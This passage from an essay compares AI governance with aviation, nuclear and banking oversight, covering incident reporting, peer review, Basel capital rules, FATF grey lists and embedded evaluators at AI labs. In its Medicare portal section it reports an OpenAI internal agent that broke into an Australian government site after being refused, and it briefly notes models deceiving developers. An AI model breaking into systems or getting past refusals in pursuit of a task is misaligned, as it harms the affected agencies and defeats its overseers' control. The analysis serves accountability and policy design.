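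Aircraft also change slowly. More than five years passed between Boeing's launch of the 737 MAX and the FAA's approval in 2017, and a new ICAO standard takes about two years on average from proposal to adoption. A frontier model may be outdated by the time a standard is adopted. An international AI organisation could give expert groups authority to update technical standards within months, but national regulators would have to keep up, and a third of ICAO's members already struggle to amend their aviation rules in time.

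The incentives also differ. Airlines need to land abroad to sell international flights, and most governments want both foreign visitors and foreign markets for their own airlines. If Europe bans an unsafe airline, passengers can usually fly with another. A country that banned American AI because the United States had failed an audit might have no equally good substitute, so the ban could hurt that country more than the United States. The United States also does not always want foreigners to have access to its AI, as its June 2026 order against Anthropic showed. Companies do have an interest in common rules, since differing national standards raise their costs. Trager and colleagues nevertheless acknowledge that the major powers' interests align more on aviation than on AI.

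Military use is a further gap. The Chicago Convention applies only to civil aircraft, and the proposed AI organisation would likewise exclude systems that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services. A country could therefore have its civilian regulator certified while rapidly developing AI in a military laboratory closed to auditors. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that many AI laws already exempt defence and national security, and that the rules for these areas are often unpublished. Civil and military uses are also harder to separate for AI than for aircraft, because an army can use the same language model as a bank.

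## Reporting accidents and reviewing peers

ICAO's audits check whether a country applies existing safety rules. Many of those rules exist because an aircraft crashed and investigators worked out why. An industry can learn from a failure only if someone reports it, but a pilot who does so can lose a licence, and a company can lose customers. Aviation and nuclear power therefore require people to report failures and give some protection to those who do. Nuclear operators also review each other's plants, which can reveal a problem before it causes an accident.

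### Investigation without blame

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, investigators work only to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. It must quickly notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built, and each of them can send a representative. A preliminary report is due within 30 days and a final one, if possible, within a year.

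Indonesia met the 30-day deadline after the first 737 MAX crash, but quick and accurate information did not prevent the second. That information came from the two flight recorders, one of which stores data such as speed, altitude and control positions, while the other records sound in the cockpit. Airlines also analyse data from ordinary flights to find dangerous habits, such as landing too fast, before anyone is hurt. Annex 13 restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements outside accident investigations, so that crews have less reason to fear them. American law also bars plaintiffs seeking damages from using the official accident report as evidence, though they can use other evidence.

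The US confidential reporting system grew out of one airline's failure to warn others about a hazard. In December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach, but their company had warned only its own pilots.

Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. NASA cannot punish them, and the FAA, which can, has agreed not to use the reports against them. Someone who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, though the FAA can still record the violation. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or people who lack the skill to do their jobs. The reports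 cannot be used to measure how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

### The delay after Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor exploded at 1.23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, about 68 hours later, after a nuclear plant in Sweden had detected the fallout. The delay mattered because iodine tablets protect people best when taken before or soon after exposure.

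Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A country must immediately notify the IAEA and any country that might be affected if a radioactive release could cross a border and affect safety there, but it can send further details later. Each country also names a contact point that can receive warnings at any hour. The convention has no penalty for failing to report, and the country that had the accident is the first to judge whether it is serious enough to report.

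The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) followed in 1990. It runs from 1 to 7, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. A rating can reflect harm to people and the environment, loss of control over radioactive material inside a plant, and failure of safety systems. Because safety failures count, a near miss can be rated even if no radioactive material escapes. The scale is better for explaining an event than for deciding when to raise the alarm. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at level 4, then 5, and raised it to 7 only a month after the accident began.

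| System | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Protection for the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex 13 | An aircraft accident or serious incident | As quickly as possible | The other countries concerned and, for larger aircraft, ICAO | Limits on other uses of recordings and statements |
| US confidential reporting | Any safety concern, voluntarily | Ten days to qualify for immunity | NASA | Anonymity and limited immunity |
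| Early Notification Convention | A release that could affect another country | Immediately | Affected states and the IAEA | None, since the reporter is a government |
| INES | An event at level 2 or above, voluntarily | 24 hours | The IAEA | None |

### Hostages of each other

The worst accident at an American nuclear power station also followed a missed warning. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators misunderstood what was happening and cut the flow of cooling water, and about half the reactor core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, and the operators there had made the same mistake. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors had wanted to alert other plants, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island.

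American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. Many team members work at other companies' plants. The team watches operators, checks maintenance and interviews staff, and INPO then gives the plant a confidential rating from 1 (the best) to 5.

*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how these ratings affected behaviour. INPO announced them at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant had to face people who could lose their own businesses if that plant had an accident. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when setting premiums. Rees also stressed that INPO needed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's backing, because companies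 knew that the government could shut a plant if their peers failed to improve it.

Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, shows why that mattered. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In 1987, the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a harsh assessment of its management, and the company's two top executives soon left.

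By the industry's figures, a typical US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the early 1990s. Reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and around 90% by the early 2000s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because every nuclear power company joined and there is no comparison group. During the same period, the commission was also writing new rules and stationing inspectors at every site, and companies earned more when their reactors ran without interruption. The economist Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety did not worsen, and by some measures improved, at plants whose owners became more exposed to market prices.

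### Weaker reviews abroad, and Fukushima

After Chernobyl, nuclear operators created the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) to carry out similar reviews in every country. It began work in 1989, with members on both sides of the Cold War. But in many countries no equivalent of the American commission backed WANO, and for its first two decades it did not grade plants as INPO did.

Governments review each other under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which took effect in 1996. Every three years, each member writes a report on its own nuclear safety and answers questions from the others. The other members do not inspect its plants, and a country faces no penalty for ignoring their advice.

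Japan belonged to the convention, and its operators belonged to WANO. In 2008, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could hit its Fukushima Daiichi plant, which was prepared for less than six. TEPCO did not build new defences and gave the regulator the 15-metre estimate only four days before the tsunami of March 2011. Three reactors melted down, and a parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO.

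Japan's regulator had also failed to protect people who reported problems. In 2000, an American inspector who had worked at Fukushima told the regulator about falsified safety records. It passed his name to TEPCO and took two years to make the case public.

WANO has since made its reviews more frequent and extended them to topics such as plant design and preparation for severe accidents. Switzerland proposed amending the convention to require safety improvements at existing reactors, but the United States, Russia and others resisted, and in 2015 members settled for a non-binding declaration. Peer review seems to work best when reviewers can threaten consequences more serious than embarrassment, but governments have been reluctant to give each other that power.

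### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI gave an internal agent the task of researching public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the protections that OpenAI's public models usually have. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then turned to a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. When the site refused some requests, the agent broke in and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

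Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The break-in happened on 18 June in the United States, early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, on 10 September, 83 or 84 days later depending on which time zone the dates use.

| Step | Australian dates | Time taken |
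|---|---|---|
| OpenAI discovers the break-in | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI sends a notice | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Services Australia sees the notice | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
| Services Australia confirms the flaw | 11 to 15 September | Four days |

An aviation or nuclear reporting rule would have shortened the second step the most. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributed the wait to "validating and investigating the facts". Annex 13 and the Early Notification Convention both require a first warning before the facts are complete. A rule that gave OpenAI 72 hours from 12 August would have brought the notice forward by 26 days, while a 15-day limit would have brought it forward by only 14.

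Neither deadline would have helped OpenAI discover the break-in sooner. The company already had the equivalent of a flight recorder, and found the break-in by searching records of "billions" of test and training runs. It started that search only after the Hugging Face break-in in July, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Routinely analyzing those records, as airlines do with theirs, might have caught the agent within days. Australia could also have noticed the intrusion itself, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese asked investigators to find out why it had not.

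OpenAI sent the notice to a mailbox for public tip-offs. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not hear about the break-in until nine days later. Permanent contact points like those in the nuclear convention would have shortened this part of the delay, provided officials knew which events to pass on.

The comparison makes the older rules look slightly better than they are, because a strict copy of either the aviation or the nuclear reporting trigger might not have required any report of the Medicare break-in. The break-in did minor damage, so it was more like an aviation near miss than a crash, and the nuclear convention applies only when an accident could matter for another country's safety.

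### What counts as a serious incident

Current AI laws have the same gap. Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for a first report, from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. California's SB 53 covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. The Medicare break-in probably falls outside both definitions.

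Reports under these laws also go to the authorities that wrote them. California's emergency office has no general duty to warn Australia, whereas Annex 13 specifies which other countries need to be told about an accident. Biometric Update reports that Albanese and 21 other leaders asked governments in September 2026 to share reports of serious incidents, but the request is not binding.

The Australian government has since accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the break-in. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one that asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no duty and sets no start date. Albanese plans to introduce legislation in 2027. OpenAI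 told a parliamentary inquiry that it would support compulsory reporting.

Britain does not require AI incident reporting either. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed this among ten gaps in the country's AI safety rules. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had already called for a reporting system like those in aviation and medicine, and counted more than 10,000 AI safety incidents reported in the news since 2014.

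Such a large total is hard to interpret without a common definition. The public AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page lists the Medicare break-in alongside a consultancy's report that allegedly contained references invented by AI. Both are worth recording, but only the break-in needs an urgent call to another government. A scale modelled on INES could rate harm and failed controls separately. The Medicare case would then score low for harm and higher for the failure of controls, which other developers most need to know about.

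### Liability and the reluctance to report

Companies will report less if each report becomes evidence against them. The Australian recommendations also include exploring protection for developers who disclose incidents and near misses, similar to existing limits on how the government can use information companies share about cyberattacks. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, companies that report on time should receive some protection from penalties.

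The government is also considering a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, supports criminal liability for the people in charge because AI companies are too rich for fines to matter. The threat of prosecution could make developers more careful but also more reluctant to investigate their own records. The American aviation system compromises by protecting people who report honest mistakes while leaving deliberate violations open to punishment. Applying that distinction to AI would mean judging what the company knew and did, because the agent's persistence is weak evidence of whether anyone there was reckless.

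### Sharing among competitors

The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to an industry body like INPO. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025, its members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from attackers and worrying capabilities. The agreement could help one company fix a flaw that another has found. But the forum does not inspect or rate its members, and outsiders cannot see what they share.

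AI companies have stronger reasons than nuclear companies to keep secrets from each other. When INPO began, most American electricity companies had regional monopolies, so a good maintenance procedure gave a company little advantage over the others. An AI developer that explains how it found a flaw may reveal how it trains its models. Visits by staff from rival developers would reveal even more.

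The offshore oil industry faced a similar problem after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010. The US commission that investigated it recommended a safety institute inspired by INPO, but recognised that oil companies worried more than nuclear operators about trade secrets and antitrust law. Antitrust law allows competitors to exchange safety information in many cases, but not to use safety as an excuse to agree on prices or restrict supply. An agreement among AI companies to delay new models would carry more legal risk than a warning about a software flaw. In 2015, Congress protected companies that share information about cyber threats from antitrust claims, but that law was written for attacks on computer systems and does not clearly cover information about a model that misleads its developer.

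AI developers also have less reason to fear punishment for one another's accidents. A nuclear accident can turn the public against every reactor, while an AI company might gain customers when a rival's agent misbehaves. AI developers do not depend on a mutual insurer that can require them to accept reviews.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have turned to outside evaluators, which avoids revealing secrets to a direct competitor. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made the same commitment. The evaluators would have access similar to an employee's and could follow a model's development instead of testing only the finished product.

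The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, which it will pay directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. Other evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, is more independent. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic can make limited redactions, such as customer data and some details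 of model architecture. METR can also tell readers what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators with less access have weaker rights, and those at the lowest level need Anthropic's permission to publish.

METR's first major report after the announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the project was separate from the embedded scheme and had started earlier. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the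 details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. A government inspector with a legal right to see the full evidence could check that judgement without publishing the secrets.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. In October, it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had also just fired three employees. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, while OpenAI said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, other employees may hesitate to speak to evaluators. Mikita Balesni, one of the two, said former colleagues were already afraid to do so.

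METR has also investigated accidents. It examined the Hugging Face break-in with Redwood Research, another nonprofit, and then began work on Anthropic's incidents. It proposes to read the agents' transcripts, interview staff and study the training that might have encouraged the behaviour. Air accident investigators work in a similar way, but METR needs the company's consent. An Australian parliamentary committee wants the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Australia could make this a condition of doing business there, but it would probably need American cooperation to send investigators into offices in San Francisco.

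## Standards and market penalties: the financial model

An Australian rule on embedded experts would work only if AI companies valued Australian customers enough to accept it. Financial regulation relies on similar market pressure on a much larger scale. Neither the Basel Committee nor the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has a treaty behind it or the power to fine anyone. Governments adopt the two bodies' standards partly because domestic banks need to do business with banks abroad.

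### From Herstatt to a common standard

On 26 June 1974, German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt at 4.30 p.m., when it was still morning in New York. Other banks had already paid Herstatt in Deutschmarks that day and never received the dollars they were due in return. Franklin National Bank in the United States also failed that year. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *History*, the two collapses showed how poorly governments supervised banks' international business. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten rich countries responded by creating the Basel Committee. The economist Charles Goodhart writes that they were mainly worried about turmoil in currency markets and whether money would keep flowing between countries.

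The Basel Committee's first agreement, in 1975, divided responsibility for a bank's foreign branches between the home and host countries' supervisors so that no bank would escape supervision. In 1992, the committee added minimum standards, which allowed a host country to restrict a foreign bank if its home supervisor did not meet them. An AI agreement could also begin by settling who supervises a company that trains a model in one country and sells it in many others.

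Agreement on how much capital banks should hold came later. During the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s, supervisors saw that big international banks had less capital even as the risks to those banks grew. A country that raised its own requirements would have put its banks at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. The same concern is a common argument against regulating AI developers. In January 1987, the United States and Britain agreed on a joint standard. Banks from Japan and elsewhere then faced the possibility of having to meet it in New York and London, which gave their governments a reason to negotiate.

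The Basel Committee completed its first capital accord in July 1988. Almost every country with internationally active banks adopted it, according to BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*. The officials who negotiated the accord also supervised banks at home, so many could apply it without waiting for a treaty. The British and American AI institutes could agree on testing methods just as informally, but neither can require developers to use them.

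### The capital ratio

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money that belongs to its shareholders and can absorb losses before depositors lose anything. The Basel standard compares capital with the bank's assets, counting risky assets more heavily:

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets × 100

Suppose a bank has $12 million of capital and $300 million of assets, divided equally among government bonds, mortgages and business loans. The risk weights are 0% for the bonds, 50% for the mortgages and 100% for the loans. Risk-weighted assets are therefore $150 million, and the capital ratio is 8%, the minimum in the 1988 accord.

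Banks complained, with some reason, that such weights were crude, since a loan to a strong company counted as much as a loan to a weak one. The committee let banks use their own models for some trading risks from 1996 and, under the Basel II accord of 2004, for the risk that borrowers would not repay. If the bank in the example calculates that its business loans deserve a weight of only 40%, its ratio rises without any change in what it owns:

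| Method | Risk-weighted assets | Capital ratio | Capital needed for 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard weights | $150 million | 8.0% | $12.0 million |
| The bank's own model | $90 million | 13.3% | $7.2 million |
| The bank's own model, with a floor at 72.5% of the standard result | $108.75 million | 11.0% | $8.7 million |

The lower weight may be right if the borrowers really are safe. But a bank that needs less capital can lend more or pay more to its shareholders, so it benefits from an optimistic model.

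### When banks grade themselves

For the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), supervisors asked 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions to assess the risk of the same hypothetical loans to governments, banks and large companies. They then estimated how the differences between the banks' assessments would affect a 10% capital ratio. For 22 of the banks, the ratio stayed within one percentage point of 10%. For the outliers, it could be as low as 8% or as high as 12%.

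The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but disagreed about how likely each was to default and how much a default would cost. The committee thought one reason might be that these borrowers rarely default, which leaves little data for estimating the risk. The banks disagreed most about loans to governments.

These estimates assume that each bank would treat its real loans to governments, banks and companies as it treated the hypothetical ones. The study did not establish that any bank had manipulated its model. In the committee's wider data on more than 100 banks, up to three-quarters of the variation in credit risk weights came from differences in what the banks owned, and the rest came from the practices of banks and supervisors. In the accompanying announcement, *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (Basel Committee, 2013), the committee's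 chairman, Stefan Ingves, said that supervisors and banks were already using the results to make the calculations more consistent.

AI developers are in a similar position when they judge how dangerous their own models are. They have an incentive to estimate low, because a higher estimate could delay a release or require them to pay for more protections. They also have little data on the worst outcomes. Two developers might agree that a new model is more dangerous than an old one and still disagree about whether it is dangerous enough to restrict.

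A regulator could run the same kind of exercise for AI by giving every developer's safety team the same AI model to assess and comparing their conclusions. This would reveal which teams were unusually lenient, but it could miss errors that all the teams shared. Regulators could also set minimum protections that apply whatever a developer's own assessment finds, much as the floor in the table limits a bank's model. An equivalent of capital would be harder to find, because a bank can cover an unexpected loss with its shareholders' money, but no reserve held by an AI developer could undo the release of a dangerous model's weights.

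### The 2007–08 crisis and its reforms

Banks entered the crisis with too much debt, too little readily available cash, and poor estimates of their risks. As losses spread, investors stopped believing banks' reported capital ratios. Basel II was not solely to blame, because many countries had only just begun to apply it and most American banks still followed the older rules. But it had taken almost six years to prepare, and it had expanded banks' use of their own models.

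Ranjit Lall, a political scientist, argued in *From Failure to Failure* (2012) that large banks gained early access to the Basel II negotiations and shaped the rules to their advantage. Any AI standard-setter would face the same difficulty, because the companies it regulates would know most about the technology.

The Basel III reforms, first agreed in 2010, required banks to hold more and better capital, mainly ordinary shares and retained profits. Banks must also hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress. A separate leverage ratio requires capital of at least 3% of total assets, regardless of risk weights, including those from a bank's own model. For the bank in the example, that is $9 million. The committee added the floor on internal models in 2017.

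The Financial Stability Board, which replaced a weaker forum after the 2008 financial crisis, publishes a yearly list of banks whose failure could damage the world economy. As Wilkinson and colleagues explain, a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must meet planning requirements and hold extra capital. AI companies could be scored in a similar way, by how many hospitals, banks and public agencies depend on each company's models. A threshold based on training compute would not measure that dependence.

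Governments acted together after 2008 partly because all the major economies suffered bank failures and frozen credit at the same time. Poorer countries suffered too but had little say in the new rules, and Wilkinson and colleagues warn that the same could happen after an AI crisis.

Adoption of the Basel standards has been slow and incomplete. The Basel Committee began reviewing its members' rules in 2012 and publishes the results. Many members changed their rules during the reviews. But in 2014, the committee graded the European Union "materially non-compliant", partly because the EU excused banks from holding capital against a risk on certain derivatives. The EU kept that exemption, and the committee had no power to penalize it.

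One large market can delay reform in others, even when their supervisors have worked together for 50 years. The EU has applied most of the final Basel III reforms since January 2025 and is phasing in the floor on internal models until 2030. But it postponed the new rules on trading risk to January 2027 so that European banks would not face stricter requirements than their American competitors. American regulators had proposed in 2023 to raise large banks' capital requirements by about 16%, but the banks campaigned hard against the plan, and by the end of 2025 regulators had adopted neither it nor a replacement.

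Compliance does not guarantee safety either. On 15 March 2023, Swiss authorities said that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements. By 19 March, the bank had lost so many deposits that the government arranged its sale to a rival.

### FATF's evaluations and lists

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. Its 40 recommendations call on governments to make banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Members also have to find out who really owns companies and freeze the assets of terrorists.

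Countries then evaluate each other, as *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes in detail. A team of about five experts from other countries, including specialists in law, finance and policing, studies a country's rules and visits for around ten working days. At least 27 weeks later, all the members discuss the team's report and decide its final wording. The latest round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, gives more weight to whether a country's laws work in practice.

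FATF may put a country with serious weaknesses on its grey list, formally called "jurisdictions under increased monitoring" (FATF, 2026). A grey-listed country has agreed to fix those weaknesses by a deadline under closer monitoring. The black list is for countries with worse failings whose governments have done too little about them. FATF updates both lists three times a year.

FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 places in June, including Kenya, Vietnam and Kuwait. In October, FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from this grey list after visits confirmed that they had finished their plans. It added none, leaving 18. The black list consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF warned Vietnam that it would consider further steps unless the country made real progress by February 2027, according to National Law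 Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026).

### How a listing becomes a cost

Most of the cost of being on the grey list comes from banks' own caution. The list does not forbid any transaction, and National Law Review explains that it does not even oblige American banks to run extra checks on every customer linked to a listed country. But in 2012 HSBC agreed to pay American authorities $1.9 billion after Mexican drug cartels had laundered money through it. A bank that could face such a penalty has little reason to keep a small, barely profitable business in a country that FATF has publicly criticised.

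Many banks rate countries in automated compliance systems and update the ratings when FATF publishes its lists. A lower rating can lead a bank to ask more questions about each payment, reduce its lending limits or end a correspondent relationship, in which one bank makes payments abroad for another. A business in the listed country may then wait longer for its money, pay more or lose its access to dollars. Many private banks make these decisions separately, whereas a ban on a country's airlines requires a government order.

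*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper, estimated how grey-listing affects capital inflows, using data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 mostly emerging and developing economies, 28 of which had been on the grey list. The paper used a statistical method called lasso to choose among 2,842 possible control variables, built from measures such as exchange rates, credit ratings and American interest rates. Lasso selected the variables that best predicted either capital inflows or a listing. Controlling for these, an ordinary regression then estimated the effect of the listing.

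Around the time of the listing, quarterly capital inflows were lower by an average of 7.6% of quarterly GDP, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.6% to 10.5%. For a country with a GDP of $100 billion a year, or about $25 billion a quarter, that is a loss of about $1.9 billion a quarter.

The size of the effect depends on the period chosen. The main estimate covers three quarters on either side of the announcement, and with only one quarter the fall is 4.8%. Listings make up only 0.7% of the observations. FATF lists countries because their controls are weak, and investors might have avoided some of them even without the listing. Earlier studies had mixed results, and some found little or no effect.

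Lagarda and Verastegui studied 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list, and found a smaller drop in inflows of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter in the same example. They also compared inflows just before and just after publication and found a fall of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points, which is good evidence that the listing itself matters as well as the weaknesses behind it. When a country left the list, only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows returned, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. Some of the missing money may have moved to informal channels or cryptocurrency, which the data do not cover.

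Even the smaller estimate implies a substantial penalty for a list with no legal force. The effect was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, so a similar list for AI might put little pressure on the countries that lead its development.

### Compliance without less crime

Pressuring governments to adopt rules is useful only if the rules reduce crime, and neither study measured whether they do. Ronald Pol argued in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) that the rules barely reduce crime. He estimated that authorities recover less than 0.1% of criminal money and that compliance costs more than 100 times the amount recovered.

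Both figures rely on rough guesses about how much money criminals make and what businesses spend on compliance. The amount recovered also leaves out crimes deterred because laundering the proceeds was too difficult, and cases that police solved with bank records. Still, those who defend such an expensive system should have to prove that it works, and after more than 30 years they have not produced good evidence that it prevents much crime. An AI regime could fail in the same way if nobody checked whether accidents and misuse declined.

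Poorer countries struggle most with the rules. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said that evaluators had found low effectiveness in 84% of the outcomes they assessed in the least developed countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. A government with few trained investigators may respond to a listing by copying another country's laws, which is quicker than building a police unit that can use them. Meanwhile, migrants' families and honest businesses face delays and lose banking services. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that in October 2026 FATF agreed to introduce assessments tailored to countries with little capacity, so that they can begin with the most useful reforms.

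### Financial bodies as models for AI

The best-known proposal is in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. They called for a Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled partly on the Financial Stability Board, through which national regulators would work together to prevent AI crises and contain any that occurred. The board would work alongside a scientific panel and an arms control arrangement between the United States and China. Technology companies would help make the rules, because Bremmer and Suleyman thought governments could not control AI without them.

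A stability board for AI would have far fewer government powers to coordinate than its financial counterpart does. Central banks can demand data from banks every day and lend them enormous sums in an emergency. Most governments cannot require a frontier developer to report what its models are doing, and few could help if a model that thousands of companies relied on suddenly failed. Inviting developers to help write the rules would bring knowledge that governments lack, but the history of Basel II suggests developers would also use the opportunity to weaken the rules.

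Wilkinson and colleagues propose building that capacity before a crisis by giving national AI institutes formal emergency powers and budgets, with conditions for using them agreed in advance. Developers and governments would also prepare ways to shut down a model or distribute an urgent repair, and circuit breakers like those stock exchanges use to halt trading when prices fall too fast. This is a more practical starting point than a new international board, because a country could begin alone and would benefit even if no other country followed.

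Ho and colleagues name FATF, ICAO and the IAEA as models for an Advanced AI Governance Organization, but consider it unresolved how to persuade states to take part. Trager and colleagues proposed a certification scheme that also borrows from FATF and would encourage participation by restricting trade with countries that stay outside.

### Who controls access to AI

FATF's lists work because nearly every country needs international payments and fairly few banks provide them. An AI equivalent would need something that developers or countries cannot easily do without, and companies with a reason to withhold it.

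Restricting access to advanced chips is the closest AI equivalent to the market penalties used in finance. Nvidia designs many of the best chips and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict exports of chips or the machines that make them. These governments could back a safety list with chip restrictions like those in Belfield's proposed treaty. But they already use export controls to hold back China, so China would probably see a safety list run by the same governments as part of that effort.

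Cloud companies resemble banks more closely, because they have continuing relationships with customers and can stop serving one within minutes. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report large training runs for models that could help with cyberattacks. But the main providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are unlikely to be neutral gatekeepers. All three develop their own frontier models, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested billions in Anthropic and OpenAI, so each could gain by cutting off a competing developer. Developers with their own data centres would not need a cloud provider.

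Customers may be better able to put pressure on the leading developers, which need revenue from abroad to pay for their data centres. The European Union can already restrict a model that breaks its rules, and other countries could refuse to buy AI for public services from a developer that rejects independent testing. Financial regulation offers a narrower precedent in an EU law that has applied since January 2025, which lets regulators oversee technology companies on which many banks depend. The companies they designated that November include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and they could examine AI suppliers in the same way. A small country acting alone would have little leverage, as with aviation bans.

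Insurers could charge careless developers more, or refuse to cover businesses that use their models. They have good reason to estimate risk accurately, since they pay when their estimates are too low. But they need records of past losses to set prices, and for frontier AI these barely exist. In late 2025, the American insurers W. R. Berkley and Great American sought permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. An exclusion puts pressure on developers only if customers or the law require insurance, and a very rich company might prefer to cover its own losses. No insurer could cover the largest catastrophes, just as private insurers cannot cover the full cost of a major nuclear accident.

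Any of these penalties would be hardest to use against the countries where most frontier developers work. FATF has the same problem with powerful states. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but Russia is on neither list. In 2016, FATF gave the United States its lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but never put it on the grey list. A new evaluation is due out in December 2026. For AI, the United States would be both the country that most needed evaluating and the one with the most control over chips and cloud services, so the penalty for a bad result would have to come mainly from foreign customers.

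## What governments and companies have agreed so far

Governments have not agreed on any international penalty of this kind for AI. Six arrangements existed or were on offer by early December 2026, and all depend on consent. None allows outsiders to inspect a developer that refuses, or to punish a government that breaks its commitments.

| Arrangement | Members | Legal force | Information shared | Inspection rights | Penalties |
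|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | United States and China | Political understanding | Views on risks, and warnings of incidents (not yet defined) | None | None |
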